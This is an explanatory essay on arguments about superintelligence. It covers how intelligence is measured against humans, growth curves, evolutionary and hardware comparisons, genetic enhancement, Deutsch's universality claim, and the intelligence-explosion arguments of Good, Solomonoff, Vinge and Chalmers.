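# Arguments from human intelligence for the possibility and speed of superintelligence

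## Superintelligence and the reasons for measuring it against humans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess program Fritz doesn't qualify because, although it plays much better than people do, it can do nothing else. Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s over whether such a machine could exist and how quickly it might arrive. Many of their arguments start from facts about human minds: brains exist, humans far outdo apes, and some humans far outdo others.

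Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual work a capable human can do. AI companies usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead uses economic growth, calling takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Such growth would still be extremely rapid by historical standards, so two people can disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" while expecting much the same events.

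### Why humans are the yardstick

Humans are the only known example of a mind that does science and builds technology, so anyone who wants to know what such a mind can do, or how one comes about, has a single case to study. Comparison with people is also useful in practice. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that it shows when AI can take over human tasks, and that policymakers and the public already have a feel for what people can and cannot do.

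In theory, intelligence can be measured without reference to humans. The Legg-Hutter score, devised by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, rates an agent by its average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. But nobody can compute it exactly, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter wrote with other Google DeepMind researchers, still uses humans in its working definitions. It defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The definition specifies a date because people perform better with better tools and textbooks. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving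 it the task.

There is less agreement about which humans to use. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no definite reference point. The choice affects results. Romero and colleagues report that experts average about 70 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions and leading models scored 85 to 88, while in other tests the best AI agents reached only 50 to 70 per cent of human performance. The objection seriously weakens any claim that AI has just reached human level, but it matters less for the idea of superintelligence, which requires outperforming everyone by a wide margin.

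AI systems in late 2026 exceed humans in some respects and fall short in others. Genewein and colleagues write that these systems are already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough, and have produced proofs that had eluded the best mathematicians. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, sets a higher bar for AGI than the median human. He defines it as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and he judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes how the model rebuilt a notoriously hard 1941 literature course as a website, a job he thought would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the model did not notice.

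Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, show a similar split. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence of fast gains in abilities relevant to AI research. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

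### Possibility, headroom and speed

Writers on superintelligence often treat three conclusions as one, though each needs different evidence. The most modest is that general intelligence is physically possible, since brains are physical objects and have it. This doesn't show whether or when engineers can achieve it in silicon.

A stronger conclusion is that much more intelligence is possible than humans have. It requires an argument for large headroom, meaning a large gap between human ability and the highest ability that is physically possible. The existence of brains cannot establish this, since brains could be physical and still be close to that limit.

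I. J. Good's argument that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" is about speed, so it needs facts about rates of improvement. We could know how far machines can surpass humans without knowing how long that would take. Genewein and colleagues likewise separate how smart machines can get from how quickly they will get there.

The philosopher David Thorstad shows that a person can consistently accept that superintelligence is possible and reject the claim that it will arrive quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level. He also doesn't claim that explosive growth is physically impossible. He argues that the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude is extraordinary,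 and that its defenders have not produced evidence to match. The example of the human brain does not answer this objection, because Thorstad has already conceded everything the brain's existence can prove.

### What IQ and g measure

Claims about headroom and speed treat intelligence as a quantity, but IQ, the familiar measure of it, is a ranking. The maker of a typical test gives it to a large sample, ranks the raw scores within each age group, and converts each rank into a position on a bell curve centred on 100. *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* applies this procedure to 24 million simulated people, in age groups of about 11,000. The curve has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a score of 115 means that a person did better than about 84 per cent of their age group, and 130 means better than about 98 per cent. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting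 test scores, explains that this conversion imposes the bell shape, so the raw scores need not have had it. If everyone became able to solve twice as many problems, and psychologists recalibrated the test, the average IQ would still be 100.

"Twice as intelligent" therefore has no set meaning. Compare three kinds of scale:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the Mohs scale of hardness, which *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* uses as its example, a higher number means that one mineral scratches another, and the steps are unequal.
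- An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. Celsius is one.
- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives kelvin as an instance. Only here does "twice" make sense. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C, since in kelvin the two are 293 and 283.

Specialists disagree about what type of scale IQ is. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* calls it "at best" an ordinal scale. Riot IQ, a test vendor, treats it as an interval scale, on which the gap from 80 to 90 equals the gap from 110 to 120. Riot IQ agrees, however, that a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as a person with an IQ of 70.

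IQ rests on a statistical finding called the general factor, or g. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the common factor that statisticians extract from that pattern. It accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. It is also stable across tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that two different sets of tests rank people in much the same order. Researchers still don't know what produces the pattern. Most read g as a cause of test performance, but it could instead be a consequence of that performance.

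A more serious limit for arguments about machines is that virtually all the evidence on the structure of intelligence comes from differences between people, as *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* stresses. An ability that all humans had equally would not show up in g, even if it set humans far apart from apes. So g describes variation within the human range, the span between the weakest and the best human at a task, and doesn't measure how far that range lies above a chimpanzee or below a possible machine. AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without this literature, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes, and some critics deny that general intelligence exists.

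These points apply to every claim about amounts of intelligence. Thorstad quotes two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who take as their minimum target a general intelligence "2-3 orders of magnitude" above the human level. That means a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence, and IQ can't measure such ratios. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Comparing those two gaps requires at least an interval scale that covers mice, people and machines. IQ stops being meaningful far below the level of such a machine, because the highest-ranked of eight billion people would score about 195 and no living person would hold a rank that corresponds to a higher score.

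Researchers are trying to build a better scale. Romero and colleagues grade test questions by the share of the world's population that could answer them, with each step up a level dividing that share by the same factor, so their units still come from human populations. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) instead measures difficulty against a reference machine. As a check on any ratio scale of this kind, it requires that abilities measured against different reference machines be proportional to one another, as temperatures in kelvin and rankine are. Until such a scale is accepted, anyone who says that a machine is ten times as intelligent as a person needs to say what the factor of ten measures. The factor could refer to speed, cost, memory or the number of problems solved, and it may differ between them.

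### Shapes of growth

If there were an agreed unit of intelligence, disputes about takeoff would be about which of a few curves the machines follow. Each quantity in this table starts at 1.

| Shape | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 1 a year) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential (doubles every year) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
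| Hyperbolic (percentage rate rises) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no finite value |
| Levelling off (ceiling of 10) | 1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

The hyperbolic row trails all the others for four years, while its growth rate climbs from 20 per cent in the first year to 100 per cent in the fifth, and then the model reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation for such curves. If A is ability, its rate of increase is kA^r, where k is a constant and r sets the shape: r = 0 gives linear growth, r = 1 exponential, and anything above 1 hyperbolic. (The row in the table has r = 2.) To get a curve that levels off, one subtracts from the exponential equation a term that is tiny at first and later dominates. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. Supporters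 of hyperbolic models think the curve could fit for a while, perhaps across a very large rise in ability, before something stops the growth.

Thorstad calculates that the time intelligence would take to increase a thousandfold depends heavily on the shape of its growth curve. At 2 per cent growth a year it would take almost 350 years, and at a doubling every two years it would take 20. In a hyperbolic model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

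Early data are rarely enough to determine which growth curve is correct. A well-known 1960 model fitted hyperbolic growth to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Later United Nations projections, which Thorstad cites, show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The scale of measurement also affects the shape of a progress curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gained 400 points each decade would therefore improve linearly in rating and exponentially in odds, based on the same games. Ord concludes that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, it would still be unclear which numbers to give them. A claim that AI progress is exponential,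 or that it is slowing down, is incomplete without a stated scale.

### Testing an argument by analogy

Much of the argument for fast progress rests on analogies between what happened to human minds or societies and what might happen to machines. The reasoning is that because a known case and a new one share a feature, they will also share an outcome. We can test such an analogy by asking whether the cause of the outcome in the known case also operates in the new one. Inferences about speed need this test, but the inference from human brains to the possibility of general intelligence does not, because a single example is enough to show that something can exist.

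Thorstad uses world population to show that rapid growth does not guarantee more rapid growth, and one counterexample is enough for that claim. The example does not support the stronger claim that AI ability will level off too. Population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children, and nothing in AI development corresponds to that choice. Anyone who expects AI to level off needs a different reason, such as a shortage of chips or of new ideas.

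The earlier, accelerating stretch of the population curve makes a better analogy. Ord describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which population and technology grow hyperbolically over the very long run. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and the resulting better technology supports more people. If AI systems do AI research, a similar loop could occur, with more capable systems finding more ways to improve AI. But ideas for better farming and ideas for better AI may run out at very different rates, and population history provides no measurement of the rate for AI.

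## Why human intelligence may be far below what is possible

### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without planning anything. Random changes arose in animals' genes, and the ones that helped their carriers survive and breed became common. If such a process could arrive at human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead ought to be able to get there too, and sooner. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the argument in two premises:

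1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, unless something such as a war or a ban stops people from building it. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared human-level AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it.

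Chalmers's second argument for the same conclusion is that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a simulation that behaves like an intelligent person would count as AI. Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out, and John Searle objects that a simulated brain need not have a mind. Chalmers replies that engineers could build a machine that uses those quantum processes, and that a machine that acted intelligently without having a mind would change the world just as much. But simulation alone would only reach the human level, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. To argue that AI can surpass that level, Chalmers relies on methods that people can keep improving, such as machine learning and artificial evolution.

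The evolutionary argument is weakest at its second premise. Evolution has produced human-level intelligence only once that we know of, and we can't infer from one case how much luck it took.

### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Any civilisation would find that evolution had produced it, whether intelligence arises on nearly every planet that has life or on only one in 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, call this an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have observers. If evolution needed extreme luck to produce intelligence, its success on Earth is very little evidence of what engineers can do.

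Philosophers disagree about how much a person can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a thought experiment in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms, while tails would put only one person in a hundred there, so your room number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people. You then start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and your room number brings you back to even odds.

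The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. There would be vastly more of them if intelligence evolves easily, so the assumption restores the evolutionary argument almost completely. But it would also outweigh nearly any biological evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, and it would require anyone who gave even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many people like us to become certain of it. Readers who find these implications absurd need biological evidence to support the evolutionary argument instead.

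The best such evidence comes from animals outside our own ancestry, since the selection effect doesn't guarantee that they will be clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. So did crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So evolving learning and tool use from a simple nervous system probably doesn't take extraordinary luck.

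Shulman and Bostrom see several gaps in this evidence. Nervous systems evolved only once, so that step could have been arbitrarily hard. Octopus and crow brains may work in ways that would never scale up to human abilities, much as a chess program can't grow into a general intelligence. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although that may be because humans wiped out or crowded out their rivals.

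The economist Robin Hanson uses the timing of evolution to estimate how many very improbable steps it needed to produce intelligence. He imagines people who have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful runs, a lock that would normally take a million years takes only a fraction of the hour, about as long as any other hard lock. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time between one hard lock and the next, so plenty of spare time suggests few hard locks. Earth's spare time is the roughly one billion years for which it will remain habitable. Hanson calculates that if evolution had needed seven very improbable steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as ours. On the same model, at most one such step is likely to have occurred in the six million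 years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar facts. Intelligence took most of Earth's habitable period to evolve, and he thought this made it likely that it usually takes far longer than planets stay habitable. Both conclusions could be true if intelligence is very rare in the universe but most of the difficulty lies in a few early steps, such as the origin of life, that engineers can skip.

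Engineers can't just rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Engineers could leave out much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but nobody knows whether that would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. The evolutionary argument gives some reason to think that engineers can build human-level AI, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

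### Brains and computers compared

Chalmers accepts that physics sets some upper limit on intelligence but sees little reason to think humans are near it. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. Evolution also worked under restrictions that don't apply to engineers. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on the energy in food, and use cells as its components.

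Bostrom compares those components with electronic ones in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts reprinted as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of a basic element | about 200 cycles a second | about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of internal signals | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
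| Largest size at which a signal can cross and return within 10 milliseconds | about 0.11 cubic metres | the size of a dwarf planet |
| Number of elements | just under 100 billion neurons | as many as space, power and money allow |
| Items in working memory | four or five | as many as designers provide for |

The ratio of ten million in the first row doesn't mean that a computer thinks ten million times as fast as a person. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others, so one firing does more than one tick of a processor, and billions of neurons work at the same time. Bostrom himself wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers. But neurons are too slow to carry out long chains of reasoning quickly. Anything a person does in under a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence.

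Computers have a related weakness. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that recent gains in computing power have come mostly from using more processors at once, and some work can't be divided among them. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a job can be divided among n processors, the job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. With 95 per cent of the job divisible, a million processors finish it only about 20 times as fast, because the other 5 per cent takes just as long. Sotala adds that extra processors can still let a machine take on larger problems or consider more possibilities at once. And since the brain works in parallel, a lot of thinking must divide up well.

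Skull size and the energy the body can spare limit the number of neurons in a head, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Size alone doesn't determine intelligence, since sperm whales have brains about five times as large as ours. But the physical limit on computation is very high. Sotala cites an estimate that one kilogram of ordinary matter could perform at most 10^40 operations a second. Estimates of what it would take to simulate a human brain in real time range from 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second, so even the highest is a million billion times below that limit. This is good evidence that far more computation is possible, but weaker evidence for far greater intelligence, since nobody knows how much ability the extra computation would add.

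### Memory, mistakes and copying

People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, so they work through anything more complicated in pieces. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might directly see relationships that people have to figure out laboriously.

Human reasoning also has known faults. When people are asked how much a company will grow over the next five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. Sotala notes that overconfidence and hindsight bias are less common among people who score higher on tests of general intelligence, which suggests that some of these errors come from limited processing power. A machine might never make these errors, but one that learns from human writing could pick them up, so this advantage is less certain than the hardware advantages.

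Software's most dependable advantage is that it can be copied. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and training before doing skilled work, and American parents spent between $216,000 and $252,000 per child over the first 18 years, according to figures Sotala gives. A new copy of a program can be ready as soon as its files are copied, and it has all the skills of the original. AI companies already run many copies of one model at once. Copies with the same goals could also avoid much of the conflict that slows human organisations.

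The ability to edit digital minds could matter even more. Researchers could try thousands of changes on separate copies of a program and keep whichever worked, which nobody could do with living brains. Better software has sometimes improved performance more than better hardware has. On one production-planning problem, performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster machines contributed a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms contributed roughly 43,000. Sotala cautions that many advantages of digital minds depend on their being easy to understand and modify. Copying a trained neural network is trivial, but changing one of its abilities without affecting the others can be very hard.

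### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at jobs that divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, as people can do things that no other animal can.

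Speed is the easiest to put into numbers. A simulated researcher who thought 10,000 times as fast as a living one would get 10,000 days of thinking, or a little over 27 years, from each day in the outside world. She would finish a four-year doctoral thesis in three and a half hours. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a similar estimate from Bostrom, of an afternoon. If she thought a million times as fast, an eight-hour working day would give her about 900 years of thinking.

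The rest of the world wouldn't speed up with her. A teacup dropped from a height of one metre would seem to her to take about 75 minutes to reach the floor. (Bostrom says several hours, which is too long.) A laboratory experiment that takes a week would seem to take 192 years. She could do mathematics at close to full speed, but in biology she would spend most of her time waiting for results, unless she could replace experiments with calculation. Much smaller differences in speed still add up. Sotala calculates that a mind 10 per cent faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking every year.

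A fast mind can do most of what a group of slower ones can, without splitting up the work or explaining things to colleagues. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually create the other two, so in the long run all three could do the same things. Quality is the hardest to measure because, unlike speed and numbers, it has no agreed unit.

### The genetic argument

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues that genetic variants already present in the human population could combine to produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. If he is right, existing human intelligence is far below the limit even for brains with the same basic design.

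Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, estimates that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each raising or lowering it very slightly. Everyone has a mixture of helpful and harmful variants, which mostly cancel out, just as 10,000 coin tosses nearly always give close to 5,000 heads. People therefore differ by only a small part of the possible range. Hsu puts one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, at about 100 variants, the square root of 10,000. He guesses that the mathematician John von Neumann was six standard deviations above average, which would mean he had about 600 more helpful variants than the average person. Someone with the helpful version of all 10,000 would be about 100 standard deviations above average. *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu's popular version of the argument in Nautilus, gives this as an IQ of more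 than 1,000.

That figure is too high on Hsu's own assumptions. In his example, the harmful variants are rare, and the average person has 1,000 of them, while a person three standard deviations above average has about 900. One standard deviation is therefore about 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 gives a gain of about 30 standard deviations, less than a third of what he claims. A person that far above average would still be far more intelligent than von Neumann, though Hsu doubts that IQ scores mean anything at such heights.

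The calculation assumes that the effects of the variants simply add up. There is decent evidence that they do among living people. In the family studies Hsu cites, IQ scores correlate at 0.82 for identical twins who grew up together, 0.47 for ordinary siblings and 0.05 for unrelated children adopted into the same family, so similarity in IQ roughly follows the share of genes in common. Breeders have also changed some traits greatly. After more than 100 generations of selection, the oil content of the highest and lowest strains of maize differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm hens lay nearly one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild hens.

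*The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (2016) makes a standard objection among geneticists, that genes can interact strongly even where the differences between people look additive. Hsu agrees, and explains that if harmful variants are rare, two that interact will seldom occur in the same person, so their interactions contribute little to the differences we observe. The additive pattern therefore partly reflects which combinations living people happen to have, and it may not hold for a genome that differs from the average by a thousand variants. The benefit of each improvement might shrink once hundreds of others were in place, or the brain might run short of energy.

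Direct tests are inconclusive. *Analysis of genetic dominance in the UK Biobank* searched for one kind of departure from additivity, in which two copies of a variant don't have twice the effect of one. It found 175 places in the genome where this happens across more than 1,000 traits, but there could be many more, because such effects are much harder to detect than additive ones. *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* (2026) describes a genetic study of 1,238 people with an average IQ of around 170, which suggested that very high ability is genetically continuous with the normal range. This supports Hsu's argument up to between four and five standard deviations above average. There are no data beyond the most intelligent living people. On this evidence, gains of a few standard deviations past them seem plausible, but 30 is a long extrapolation and 100 isn't credible.

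All of this would take a long time. Couples who use IVF could choose among their embryos by genetic score, as Shulman and Bostrom discussed in a 2014 analysis. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* extends their work and finds that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most about 9 IQ points with the genetic data of 2016 and 2017, while Hsu hoped for 15 or more. Getting near his extreme case would require editing thousands of places in the genome, and researchers had not identified the effects of most of them. By 2017 the known variants explained barely 5 per cent of differences in intelligence.

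### Are people already universal thinkers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He rejects the idea that machines could think in ways that people cannot. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, has defended a similar view.

The theory of computation makes Deutsch's claim more plausible. A simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that the most advanced computer can run. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can also follow any program step by step, including the program of a superintelligent machine. Deutsch's claim concerns understanding as well as calculation, but he thinks universality works the same way in both. In his view, a mind either can create new explanations or it can't, so a machine could surpass people only in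 speed and memory, and people can increase both by using computers. alanf, who defends Deutsch on the forum LessWrong, argues that if people ever learn to write programs with general intelligence, memory and processor speed will no longer limit what people can understand.

The view that humans have crossed a threshold that apes haven't, and that there is no second threshold above it, is a serious challenge to the idea of quality superintelligence. If it is right, the usual way of explaining that idea, by comparison with animals, fails. The view also explains how brains that evolved for hunter-gatherer life could work out quantum mechanics.

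One difficulty is that people vary so much. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out to Deutsch that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people can't reliably add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch generally attributes differences between healthy people to their knowledge and interests. That may account for some of the gap, but it is hard to test, because any failure to learn something can be explained as a lack of interest.

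The stronger reply is that universality may not matter much even if humans have it. A contributor to *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* points out that a truly universal computer has infinite memory and a human doesn't, so limits of quantity can amount to limits of quality. At one operation a second, the person with the pencil would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to simulate one second of brain activity, even on the lowest estimate of the required computation that Sotala reports. She could also carry out every step correctly without understanding what the program was doing, just as someone could work through a chess program by hand and have no idea why it sacrificed a rook.

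A person could hand the work to a computer, as Deutsch would suggest, but the computer would then do most of the thinking, and she would still have to take in its results through a working memory of four or five items. If machines found explanations in an afternoon that took her a lifetime to absorb, she could not keep up, even though she would still be a universal explainer. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that a machine greatly outperform people, so greater speed and memory would be enough to produce a superintelligence even if Deutsch is right about universality.

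## Why smarter machines might quickly build still smarter ones

Even if machines can far surpass people, they might take centuries to do it. The main reason to expect faster progress is that people design machines by thinking. A machine that thought better than its designers should be able to design a better machine than they could, and that machine should be able to design a still better one. Writers on the subject call this process recursive self-improvement.

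### Good's intelligence explosion

As early as 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, described how machines might learn and so improve themselves. He concluded that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War, predicted that machines would take over the design of machines. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes a 1959 report in which Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could work on designing a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur.

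Later writers start from the version of this argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the passage Chalmers quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

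Chalmers supplies a step that Good left out. A machine that is better than people at design can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. If people designed that machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

Good's argument has two gaps. First, it compares the machine with any one person, but AI is the work of thousands of people who use each other's tools and results. A machine slightly better than the best single engineer might still be unable to match the whole field, unless its owners could run thousands of copies. The second, more serious gap is that a series of machines, each better than the last, need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because each improvement could be smaller than the one before.

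Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. He underestimated how hard the first such machine would be to build. That mistake doesn't refute his argument about what would happen afterwards, but it is a reason to distrust anyone's sense of how hard the later steps would be. He did better on the technology, since he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading systems are artificial neural networks.

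### Solomonoff's equations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985), a pioneer of machine learning, allowed about ten years between a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving ability and one that matched the entire computer science community. He thought that was long enough to build ten thousand copies of the first machine.

His model has a simple loop. Money buys artificial researchers, researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing means that the same money buys more artificial researchers. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending. Then:

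- dc/dt = Rx, so the community grows faster when computing is cheap.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac, so a community twice as large makes computing cheaper at twice the percentage rate.

Solomonoff chose the constant A so that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because the community's growth rate depends on the square of its size, c becomes infinite at a finite date.

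He assumed that ten thousand brain-sized machines would cost $100 million by 2025 and that someone would then spend $10 million a year on them. On those figures, the infinite point comes about 11 years later. Solving his equation shows that most of the growth happens late. The community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8, and reaches a hundred times after 10.9. Changing the spending has a less than proportional effect on the wait. Ten times as much money shortens it to 4.6 years, and a tenth as much lengthens it to 21.5.

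Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down, and he relied only on a growth factor of 100. Even that depended on computing continuing to get cheaper through technologies that nobody had yet discovered, and he said we have only "a faith based on performance of the past" that they would be found.

Solomonoff's explosion comes entirely from the number of researchers, so it doesn't require any machine to be smarter than a person. It assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In an afterthought, he suggested that a machine with n times one person's capacity would produce much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human colleagues have to talk.

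### Vinge's shorter steps

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the idea famous as "the Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution, noting that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run experiments in their heads instead of trying things out in the world. He thought machines that ran such mental experiments much faster would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals.

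Vinge also saw that greater speed might not be enough. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight, and he called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly" superhuman. If machines rapidly gained speed alone, they might therefore produce a great deal of human-quality work but nothing better.

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This forecast, which is still open, rested mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also said that if such intelligence failed to arrive, hardware progress would level off because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. So in his account the intelligence explosion depends on machines being able to do that design work.

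### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned these ideas into an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which one is false:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers considers these periods cautious and says that "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the later steps. Each premise also applies only if no "defeater" occurs, such as a war or a ban.

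He argues for human-level AI from evolution and brain simulation, but his case for going beyond that level rests on methods that people can keep improving. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't such a method because, as he notes, having better sex doesn't produce geniuses. A learning algorithm that reached the human level could almost certainly be improved, unless our ability to create intelligence happened to reach its limit at exactly that level.

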